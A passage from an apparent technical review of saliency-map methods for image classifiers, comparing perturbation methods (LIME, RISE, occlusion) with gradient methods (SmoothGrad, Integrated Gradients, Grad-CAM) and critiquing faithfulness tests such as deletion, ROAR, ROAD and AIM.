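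SmoothGrad's average slope is ∫ f′(a) p(a) da. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p, giving −∫ f(a) p′(a) da. Substituting the formula for p′ turns this into the covariance divided by σ².

The earlier function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) has a gradient of 0 at x = 2. With σ = 1, about 16% of the noisy values fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives 0.16. C-LIME gets the same result without computing gradients. It divides the covariance between the noisy values and their scores, 0.16, by the variance of the noisy values, 1. As σ shrinks, both results approach the plain gradient.

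Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but integration by parts fails if the score jumps. Suppose f jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1. Its slope is zero everywhere else, so SmoothGrad gives 0 at x = 2, while C-LIME gives 0.24. The theorem covers ordinary ReLU networks, whose scores have kinks but no jumps.

### Why this is not a result about image LIME

C-LIME leaves out several parts of LIME:

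- It has no on/off regions. The noise changes every pixel slightly, whereas LIME hides a whole region or leaves it untouched.
- It has no kernel, so every noisy copy counts equally.
- It has no penalty on the coefficients and no limit on how many can be non-zero.

Adding back a kernel or a ridge penalty would change little. A Gaussian kernel would have the same effect as narrower Gaussian noise, so the result would still be a SmoothGrad map, but with a smaller σ. Agarwal and colleagues show that a ridge penalty of λ replaces σ² with σ² + λ in the formula, which shrinks every coefficient by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

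Switching whole regions on or off breaks the match, because it rules out the small changes that a derivative describes and takes the samples much further from the photograph. On ImageNet, Tan and colleagues found that LIME's masked copies were about 0.7 times as far from the photograph as an all-black image would be. We would expect this from blacking out half the pixels, since √½ is about 0.71.

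Agarwal and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated points, Polish company accounts and online shopping sessions, with at most 15 features in each. C-LIME and SmoothGrad nearly agreed after about 100 noisy copies. Photographs would be much harder for C-LIME. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and least squares without a penalty needs at least that many noisy copies to determine all the coefficients. SmoothGrad needs far fewer because each backward pass gives a derivative for every input value, while C-LIME gets only one score each time it runs the model.

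For images, then, the theorem mainly helps interpret SmoothGrad, whose map contains the slopes of the linear model that best fits the score on noisy copies of the image.

### Image LIME and Integrated Gradients

For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a region equals Integrated Gradients summed over the region's pixels, as long as the baseline is the filler image. Garreau and Mardaoui tested how well this holds for neural networks. They approximated each network by a linear model whose weights are the average derivatives along the straight line between the photograph and the filler image. They used averages because the derivatives at the photograph itself can be close to zero when the network is confident.

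The experiment compared LIME and Integrated Gradients on 1,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. LIME ran with nearly default settings, and Integrated Gradients used 20 steps. The Jaccard index measured the overlap between the regions with the largest positive values in each map.

| Network | Images | Layers | Top-five overlap | Top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
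| Simple network | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG-style | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VGG-style | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| VGG-style | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

An index of 0.35 means that the two lists typically share two or three of their five regions. Random lists would score about 0.05 if the image had 60 regions, so the overlap is well above chance even for InceptionV3. The chance level may be higher for CIFAR-10, because small images may have fewer regions. With 20 regions, it would be about 0.15.

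The overlap is only in which regions rank highest. Garreau and Mardaoui report that the coefficients were quite different. They also used LIME's default filler, each region's mean colour, as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. An Integrated Gradients map with the more common black baseline might agree with default LIME much less.

When the approximation works, 20 gradient computations replace 1,000 runs of the model. But the experiment measured only agreement with LIME, so it doesn't show which of the two maps is more faithful.

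### Why the overlap falls

Integrated Gradients fades all the regions together, while LIME hides some and leaves others fully visible. This makes no difference for a linear model, but it can for a curved one. Suppose an image has two regions with visibilities z₁ and z₂, which can take any value from 0 to 1, and the score is

f = z₁² · z₂

LIME's masks use only 0 and 1, so the score is 1 if both regions are visible and 0 otherwise. If all masks are weighted equally, LIME gives each region ½. Integrated Gradients raises both visibilities, t, from 0 to 1 together. The derivative is 2t² for the first region and t² for the second, which average ⅔ and ⅓ over that path.

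Both maps are correct. LIME's map does not reflect the steeper response to the first region because LIME never partly fades a region. Integrated Gradients does not evaluate the model on images with one region visible and the other hidden.

Deeper networks can combine regions in more complicated ways, which probably explains much of the falling overlap. Network size doesn't explain it, since the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network had about half as many parameters as the 4-layer one. But seven networks are too few to isolate the effect of depth, especially because they also differ in accuracy and the deepest ones were tested on different images.

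For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the two kinds of map are no longer connected. The forest's score changes only in jumps, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists, and Integrated Gradients gives a blank map. LIME still works because it compares the scores themselves. The map is blank because gradients are the wrong tool for this model, not because the forest ignores the image.

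### Eight methods as linear approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods as local function approximations. Each method fits a linear model to the original model, but the methods differ in their neighbourhood (the altered copies used for the fit) and in their loss (how they measure its errors). Formally, each method chooses the linear model g that minimises

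E[ loss(f, g) ]

averaged over the neighbourhood. The loss can compare the two models' scores or their gradients.

| Method | Altered copies | What the fit compares |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | scores |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | whole image faded by a random amount | gradients |
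| Gradient × Input | whole image faded, by an amount shrinking to zero | gradients |
| LIME | random masks with LIME's weights | scores |
| KernelSHAP | random masks with Shapley weights | scores |
| Occlusion | one region hidden at a time | drops in score |

Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad fits this account because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and the gradient with the smallest average squared distance to many others is their mean, which SmoothGrad computes.

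With plain masks, RISE ranks regions in the same order as LIME with equal weights, so it belongs with the masking methods, though it isn't one of the eight. Han and colleagues exclude the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation because these methods can produce different maps for networks that compute the same function. They also exclude Grad-CAM.

The account suggests a better way to group these methods than by whether they use perturbations or gradients. Han and colleagues applied them to a small neural network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar results, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input formed another cluster. Integrated Gradients was closer to LIME than to SmoothGrad, even though it uses gradients.

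One cluster measures sensitivity and the other measures contribution. Suppose a linear model gives a pixel a weight of 3 and the pixel's value is 0.5. SmoothGrad gives it 3, the rate at which the score changes with the pixel's value. LIME with a black filler and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both give it 1.5, its contribution to the score compared with a black pixel. If the pixel is black, its sensitivity is still 3 but its contribution is 0.

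Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, found the same pattern in simulated data, where they knew the correct formula. One input averaged 2 and added its own value to the output, so its gradient was about 1. Integrated Gradients gave it an average of about 2 with a baseline of zero and about 0 with the mean as the baseline. Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently and use different baselines, not because some are better than others. The simulation supports this for simple tabular data, but images add sampling error and far more interactions.

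### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation simpler than the model can be accurate for every kind of change. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

The proof constructs this neighbourhood as a straight line from the original image to the input where the explanation is most wrong. The error at the far end of the line is the explanation's largest error anywhere, which can't be smaller than the best linear model's largest error.

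Consider f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) again, for x between 0 and 2. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, so the gradient explanation predicts a score of 1 everywhere. This is right between 1 and 2, but off by 1 at x = 0. The best straight line, 0.25 + 0.5x, is never off by more than 0.25, so d = 0.25. The construction gives the straight path from 2 to 0, which Integrated Gradients follows with a baseline of 0. The average slope of f along this path, 0.5, predicts the scores at both ends correctly, but at x = 1 it predicts 0.5 when the score is 1.

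The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It essentially shows that a linear explanation can't match a nonlinear model everywhere. If the model is itself linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The input with the largest error may be noise that no user cares about, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that another method would do well there. It does establish that asking for the best explanation makes little sense without specifying which changes to the input matter.

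Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method by testing whether it recovers the weights of a linear model. On continuous inputs such as pixel values, SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient pass. LIME, occlusion and Integrated Gradients fail because they return each weight multiplied by the input. The test seems too strict for images, since users often want to know a region's contribution. Han and colleagues also point out that a small change to the loss would let the three failing methods recover the weights.

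Their stronger objection to masks is that hiding a feature completely can miss how the score changes at intermediate values. If the score is sin(πx) and a pixel has the value 1, replacing it with black (0) leaves the score at 0. LIME therefore gives the pixel zero, although the gradient at 1 is about −3.1. Integrated Gradients also gives zero, because the score's rise and fall along its path cancel.

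It is probably more useful to start from the change the user cares about. SmoothGrad suits questions about small fluctuations in pixel values, and masking suits questions about what happens when an object disappears. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the masking methods and Integrated Gradients were best at picking out features that could be set to zero without affecting the prediction, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best at picking out features that could be made noisy without affecting it.

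### Which disagreements are errors?

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. That figure doesn't show how many of the explanations were wrong. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both use the same score and regions, then comparing their fillers or baselines, and then measuring each method's numerical error against a longer run. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

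Some differences between maps are real errors caused by numerical approximation. LIME and RISE maps can vary with the random seed, and Integrated Gradients can be inaccurate if its path has too few steps. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with a baseline of 0. At x = 1, Integrated Gradients should give 0.99, but averaging the derivative at 20 evenly spaced points from 0.05 to 1 gives 0.87. A user can detect this error by checking whether the map's values sum to the difference in score between the image and the baseline.

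When a DeconvNet map stays nearly the same after the class changes, more computation can't fix the problem, because the map doesn't estimate an effect on the class score.

A gradient map and an occlusion map can disagree without either being wrong. The same is true of two LIME maps made with different fillers or keep probabilities. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, also counts changes in a single method's settings as a source of disagreement.

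A disagreement between methods can be informative about the model even when they differ in baseline, path or other choices. In the example above, the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.03, while replacing x with 0 lowers the score by 0.99. We need both numbers to see that the score depends on x but has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey's claim that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices is therefore too strong.

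The InceptionV3 result is harder to classify. LIME and Integrated Gradients used the same score, regions and filler, so the remaining causes of their disagreement are numerical error and the difference between hiding regions and fading them. Garreau and Mardaoui don't report longer runs that would separate the two, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between 0.35 and perfect agreement is numerical error.

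## How can a map's faithfulness be tested?

The most common test removes pixels in the map's order of importance and records how fast the model's score falls. It needs no human labels, but the result depends on how the pixels are removed, and the test closely resembles how RISE and occlusion make their maps. Researchers have proposed several other tests, but each has its own bias, so a fair comparison needs more than one test and a set of random maps as a control.

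### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the standard versions of two such tests along with RISE. Deletion works like this:

1. Run the classifier on the full image and record the probability of the class.
2. Set the N most important remaining pixels to zero, run the classifier again and record the new probability.
3. Repeat step 2 until the whole image is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

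A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means the score fell early. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good in that test. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so they can't detect a map that ranks the pixels correctly but gives them the wrong values.

Petsiuk and colleagues use different fillers for the two tests. Insertion starts from a blurred image because the first patch restored to a blank canvas would have a sharp outline, and the classifier might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Deletion replaces pixels with a constant value because blurring a small patch has little effect. A good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings and from the coarse information that survives the blur.

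They describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible. That is a questionable aim for a test of faithfulness, because a black patch can fool a classifier either by removing evidence or by looking strange, and the area under the curve doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Deletion on the toy models

With four regions, deletion gives five scores. The trapezoid rule joins them with straight lines, so the area under them is half the first score, plus the three middle scores, plus half the last, all divided by 4. For the order B, C, A, D in the AND model, this is (0.45 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.30.

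| Model | Order of deletion | Scores | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | B, C, A, D | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 |
| AND | A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.35 |
| AND | B, A, C, D | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 |
| AND | average of all orders | 0.9, 0.55, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.375 |
| OR | B, C, A, D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 |
| OR | A, D, B, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.80 |
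| OR | average of all orders | 0.9, 0.9, 0.77, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.67 |

Deletion works as intended in the OR model. LIME and RISE rank B and C first and get 0.40, the best possible area. The occlusion map is zero everywhere, so its ranking is arbitrary. If B and C happen to come last, the area is 0.80.

In the AND model, occlusion, LIME and RISE (at p = 1/2) all rank B and C above A, which gives a deletion area of 0.30. The order B, A, C, D gives a smaller, better area, because C no longer matters once B is hidden, so hiding A next lowers the model's score sooner. The best deletion result therefore goes to a map that ranks A between B and C, even though B and C have identical roles in the model.

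With the same filler, insertion ranks the two orders the opposite way from deletion, with an area of 0.55 for B, C, A, D and only 0.45 for B, A, C, D. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can happen between any two of three common criteria. The first is whether the top features are enough to keep the prediction, the second is whether removing them destroys it, and the third is how well the map's numbers match actual changes in the score. They attribute the reversals to ambiguity in the word "faithful" rather than to measurement error. The word leaves open which changes to the input count, and they think the purpose of the explanation has to settle that.

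One problem is that a map gives only a single ranking of features. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) points out that one ranking can give the best set of features at every size only if each best set contains the smaller ones. The AND model doesn't meet this condition, because the best single region to reveal is A but the best pair is B and C.

The number of pixels removed per step can also change the ranking. If deletion hides two regions at a time in the AND model, the order B, C, A, D scores 0.40 and A, B, C, D scores 0.30, which reverses their ranking in the table. Real tests take many more steps, but large steps can still hide such differences near the start of the curve, where the most important pixels are removed.

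### Why these tests favour masking methods

RISE gives a pixel a high value if the network's score tends to be lower when that pixel is black. The deletion test then blacks out the pixels with high values and rates the map as better if the score falls. If black patches on the background lower the score for "dog" only because they make the photograph look like a maze, RISE will mark that background as important and still do well on the test. A gradient map measures the effect of tiny changes, not of black squares, so it doesn't have this advantage.

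The test can still show when a RISE map is mostly sampling noise, and it is a fair test if the question is what happens when parts of the image turn black. But it can't show that RISE has found the evidence the network uses on ordinary photographs.

Møller and colleagues trained a second network to produce maps that do well on insertion and deletion, using zeros, blur and noise as fillers during training. Averaged over four classifiers, its maps beat those of every other method they tried on these tests, including RISE, though on the VGG16 classifier they came fifth. They present this as a way to get more faithful maps, and it may be, but a score that a method was trained to maximise is weak evidence for that method. They also report other checks, such as how little the maps change when slight noise is added to the input.

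The filler also changes the scores. On the ConvNeXt classifier, the trained method's insertion area minus its deletion area was 0.47 with zeros and 0.26 with blur. The three methods in that comparison ranked the same with both fillers, but in the breast MRI study below, the ranking changed with the filler.

The results also depend on whether the tests track the predicted class or the correct one. Insertion and deletion follow only one class at a time, so according to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), they don't measure whether a map distinguishes that class from a similar one. Blacking out a cat's face lowers the scores for both "tabby" and "tiger cat", so a map that only highlights the cat can do well for both classes.

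### ROAR: removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of the altered images being unfamiliar to the network. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with these replacements, low accuracy probably means that the removed pixels contained information it couldn't get elsewhere.

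When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the original ResNet-50 classified only 0.5% of them correctly. A ResNet-50 retrained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact photographs. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

They also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

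In ROAR tests on photographs, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. This result badly damaged the reputation of gradient-based maps, but problems with ROAR make it weaker evidence against them than it seems.

The retrained network may use different regions of the image from the original network. Suppose an image contains two equally informative regions, B and C, and the original network uses only B. A perfect map marks B, but a network retrained without B will learn to use C, so its accuracy won't drop and the map will look useless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can mask a good ranking, so they test several levels of removal. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as testing whether a method finds the dataset's key features more than how it explains a particular model.

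The holes can also reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so ROAR cuts a hole there, and the retrained network can infer the answer from the hole's position. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map scores badly. They also trained a network on only the black-and-white masks from Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation maps of small CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. Such leakage could explain how a map that contains real information about a network can score worse than random pixels.

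### ROAD: filling the holes from their surroundings

Rong and colleagues' solution, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, their values depend on each other, so ROAD solves for all the missing values together as a system of linear equations. It then adds a little noise.

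They judged the improvement by whether two versions of the test agree. One removes the most important pixels first, and a good map should make accuracy fall quickly. The other removes the least important pixels first, and a good map should keep accuracy high. They ranked eight gradient-based methods with both versions and correlated the rankings:

| What they compared | Constant filler | ROAD's filler |
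|---|---|---|
| Most important first vs. least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retraining vs. no retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining vs. no retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining barely changes the ranking once the holes are filled in this way, so ROAD omits it. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

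But two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong, because they can share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR and ROAD are both biased toward blurry maps. They blurred maps without using the image or the network, so the blurring couldn't add information about the network. It still improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

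This isn't conclusive, because averaging neighbouring values can make a noisy estimate more accurate even though it adds no information, so some of the blurred maps may have been better. A simpler experiment by Song and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They removed half of each bird photograph at random, either as scattered pixels or as one solid rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with the scattered pixels missing and 28% with the rectangle missing, though neither "map" was based on the network. Scattered pixels are easy to reconstruct from their neighbours, but removing a large block removes whole objects.

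These tests remove blocks of pixels when they follow a smooth RISE or Grad-CAM map and scattered pixels when they follow a speckled gradient map, which gives the smooth maps an advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an example in which one method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM under ROAR, and smoothing that method's maps eliminated the difference.

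### AIM: replacing pixels with adversarial ones

*AIM* (Adversarial Information Masking; Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) replaces pixels with values from an adversarial copy of the image, one altered to make the classifier fail, rather than with a constant or an average of the neighbours. Ten rounds of gradient calculations shift each pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's error, within a fixed limit just large enough that the complete adversarial copy reduces accuracy to about chance. AIM then copies the altered pixels into the original image, once starting with the most important pixels and once with the least important, and compares the two accuracy curves.

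A random map should give two identical curves, because its "most important" pixels are no different from its "least important" ones. Hsieh and colleagues use this to check the test itself. For images, the average gap between the curves was 0.000 with AIM, 0.022 with their extended version of ROAD and −0.001 with zeros. AIM did slightly better than ROAD here, but zeros also passed, so the check can't detect every problem with a filler.

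Zeros did far worse when the question was whether the two orders of removal ranked the explanation methods alike. On ImageNet, the correlations were:

| Network | AIM | ROAD, extended | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.49 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.82 | −0.55 |
| RepVGG-B0 | 0.61 | 0.76 | −0.31 |

AIM was the most consistent of the three in 30 of 48 settings, but most of these involved sound or brain recordings. It was the most consistent in five of the nine image settings, and in none of those that used ImageNet. Hsieh and colleagues add that high consistency doesn't guarantee an unbiased test.

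AIM may also be circular, because it chooses the replacement values with the network's gradients and so might favour maps made from gradients, just as deletion favours maps made by masking. The study didn't test occlusion, LIME or RISE, so its results don't show whether this happens. Unlike deletion, AIM measures which pixels an attacker could exploit, and these need not be the ones whose absence would change the prediction.

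### A case study on breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested how much these choices matter in practice. The study explained a vision transformer that sorts breast scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. It compared seven methods on 116 test scans, removing 5% of the patches at a time. In addition to three fillers, it used attention masking, which removes a patch inside the transformer by stopping the rest of the network from drawing on it. Here are the deletion areas for a random ranking and three of the methods:

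| Ranking | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the methods were almost indistinguishable from chance, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, was slightly worse than random. The black was darker than anything in the scans, so it probably disrupted the network wherever it appeared. With attention masking, all the methods clearly beat the random ranking. A study that used only black patches could have concluded that none of these maps was faithful.

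The study also concludes that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the filler, but this seems overstated. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, took the top two places in every column, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The gap between the methods and chance changed much more than their order did.

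It is also somewhat unfair to compare Grad-CAM, which explains one class, with transformer methods that only show where the network attends, because deletion tracks the score of one class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. They infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from being given the class. However, the averaged version also ignored the signs of the gradients, so it may have lost other useful information.

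All of this comes from one transformer with an accuracy of only 57%, and attention masking, like dropping tokens, needs white-box access.

### Randomising the network's weights

Some tests change the network instead of the image. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively layer by layer, or in a single layer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't reflect what the trained network learned. A companion test trains the network on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that guided backpropagation was largely insensitive to such changes, despite its good results on other tests.

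Later papers dispute what a failure shows. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) argues that it doesn't show that a method is insensitive to weights in general. For some tasks, a convolutional network's architecture may be enough to produce a plausible picture, whatever its weights. To avoid this problem, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which the correct answer is known. Each image contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network.

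Guided backpropagation can pass this test and still ignore the later layers, as Sixt and colleagues found. The two networks had been trained for different tasks, so their convolutional layers had probably learned to respond to different things, and guided backpropagation depends on those layers.

Passing can also be weak evidence that a map is faithful. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. If so, a gradient map may change, and therefore pass, simply because it has become noisier. The effect depends on how one draws the random weights.

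The weight randomisation test is of limited use for comparing RISE with a gradient map because both usually pass. Møller and colleagues measured the rank correlation between maps before and after randomisation and found −0.02 for RISE, 0.02 for Integrated Gradients and 0.08 for the plain gradient. The test can rule out a map but can't show that it is good, because pure noise would also score about zero.

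### Models with known important features

When researchers know which features a model uses, they can check a map directly. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with classifiers limited to ten words, and the D-RISE study with a blue dot placed next to fire hydrants. *ConEx* (2026) does it more systematically with FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with separate beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. Because the images are generated, a researcher can produce the same bird without a beak, leaving no hole to fill. The change in the network's output then serves as the beak's true importance.

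This avoids the worst problem of deletion, but researchers still have to choose a definition of importance. If the "true" value of a part is the drop when that part alone is removed, an occlusion map has an advantage. Under that definition, both B and C would be unimportant in the OR model. A network trained on data with a planted clue may also rely on other clues, which the researcher has to rule out.

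### The pointing game

The pointing game looks similar but measures something else. People draw a box around each object, and a map scores a hit if its single highest point lies inside the box for the class. The result is

hits / (hits + misses)

averaged over the classes. Nothing in this formula involves changing the image or the network. It measures whether the map points where people say the object is. As *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) puts the problem, there are annotations for where a target is but none for what a network relied on. A map that correctly marks the road instead of the car counts as a miss.

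Petsiuk and colleagues also used the pointing game, with the caveat that a good map should do well if the classifier has learned to rely on objects. That assumption is often reasonable, but it is one of the things saliency maps are meant to help us check. Also, only the map's highest point counts in the game. A map that always pointed to the centre would do quite well on photographs with a large object in the middle.

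### Testing the numbers and not just the order

Deletion, ROAR, ROAD and AIM use only a map's ranking. R squared tests the numbers as well, since it measures how well a surrogate predicts the scores of masked images. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a close relative called infidelity, which works for any map whose numbers are meant to predict changes in the score:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

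For masks, the predicted change in score is the sum of the map's values for the hidden regions, and lower infidelity is better. Unlike R squared, infidelity has no adjustable intercept, so the predictions must start from the full image's score.

Infidelity depends on which masks the average includes. In the AND model, LIME gives B and C 0.3 each, while occlusion gives them 0.6 each. If the masks hide each region half the time, infidelity is 0.045 for LIME and 0.09 for occlusion. If each mask hides only one region, infidelity is still 0.045 for LIME but zero for occlusion. Each method has the lower infidelity on the kind of mask used to build its map, which is a simple case of the circularity in deletion.

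Neither measure suits every map. RISE's values include the mean score, and Grad-CAM's aren't in units of the score, so both would need rescaling before they could be used to make predictions.

### A protocol for comparing two maps

The following procedure tests whether a RISE or LIME map is more faithful than a gradient-based one for a given classifier, and it avoids most of the problems above.

1. **Fix the question.** Decide which change to the image matters, such as an object disappearing or a small fluctuation in brightness. Use the same class and the same score for both maps, either the probability or the raw number. Sarpong and Commey ask studies to state what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference image the method uses, which path it follows, how it draws its perturbations and which quantity it distributes over the features.

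2. **Match the resolution.** Divide the image into one set of regions and convert both maps to one number per region. For Integrated Gradients, add up the signed values in each region, because they are shares of a difference in score. For a plain gradient map, average the absolute values. For RISE, average the map. Repeat the comparison with a finer set of regions, since a coarse one discards whatever fine detail the gradient map got right.

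3. **Add controls.** Shuffle the numbers among the regions many times and test the shuffled maps in the same way. Because they have the same regions, they remove the same kinds of blocks. Include an edge detector, as Hooker and colleagues did, and a map borrowed from another photograph, which has realistic blobs in the wrong places. A method that doesn't beat these controls has not shown that it knows anything about the network.

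4. **Remove regions in both directions.** Start once with the most important and once with the least important, in small steps, and use at least two fillers. One of them should be a filler that neither method used to make its map. For a transformer, dropping or masking the patches inside the network is better still. Plot the whole curves, because two maps with equal areas can differ in their top few regions.

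5. **Track a second class.** Record the score of a similar class during the same runs. A map for "tabby" should lower "tabby" more than it lowers "tiger cat".

6. **Run tests that don't depend on removal.** Randomise the weights to catch maps that ignore the network. If possible, train a version of the classifier on images with a planted clue and see which map finds it.

7. **Compare the maps image by image.** Areas vary greatly between photographs. In the toy models, 0.40 is the best possible deletion area for one and worse than chance for the other. Subtract one map's result from the other's on each image, then report the average difference and its spread. Repeat the RISE or LIME map with new random masks to make sure that the difference is larger than the sampling error.

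If one map scores better with every filler, in both directions and at both resolutions, it is probably more faithful for the chosen question. If the better map depends on the filler, reporting the result for each filler is more honest than averaging them, because the average would not describe any particular change to the image.

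## Do perturbation maps beat gradient-based maps?

Perturbation maps don't beat gradient-based maps in general. In a recent test on two convolutional classifiers, RISE did better than the plain gradient, but whether it beats Grad-CAM depends on the network, the images and the metric. Møller and colleagues express the common view that gradient-based maps are fast but often unfaithful, especially for convolutional networks, while masking methods are slower but more faithful. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 support the claim about speed better than the claim about faithfulness.

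### The 2018 RISE results

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods on the ImageNet validation photographs. A lower deletion area and a higher insertion area are better.

| Method | Runs of the model | ResNet50: deletion | ResNet50: insertion | VGG16: deletion | VGG16: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8,000 (VGG16: 4,000) | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
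| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | about 440 | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE came first in every column and occlusion came last, behind Grad-CAM, so even the 2018 results showed an advantage for one masking method rather than for masking in general.

The comparison did not control for several things. On ResNet50, RISE used 8,000 masks, eight times as many as LIME. LIME's random error would have been about a third as large with the same number. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks for RISE by experiment but took LIME's from its code. They tested only one gradient-based method, Grad-CAM, and did not include a random ranking as a baseline. The deletion test also favours masking methods such as RISE.

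They also ran the pointing game, which tests agreement with hand-drawn boxes rather than faithfulness. These are the percentages of hits on two sets of photographs, VOC and COCO:

| Method | VGG16: VOC | VGG16: COCO | ResNet50: VOC | ResNet50: COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 87.3 | 50.7 | 88.9 | 55.6 |
| c-MWP | 80.0 | 49.6 | 89.2 | 57.4 |
| DeconvNet | 75.5 | 38.6 | 73.0 | 38.2 |
| CAM | – | – | 90.6 | 58.4 |

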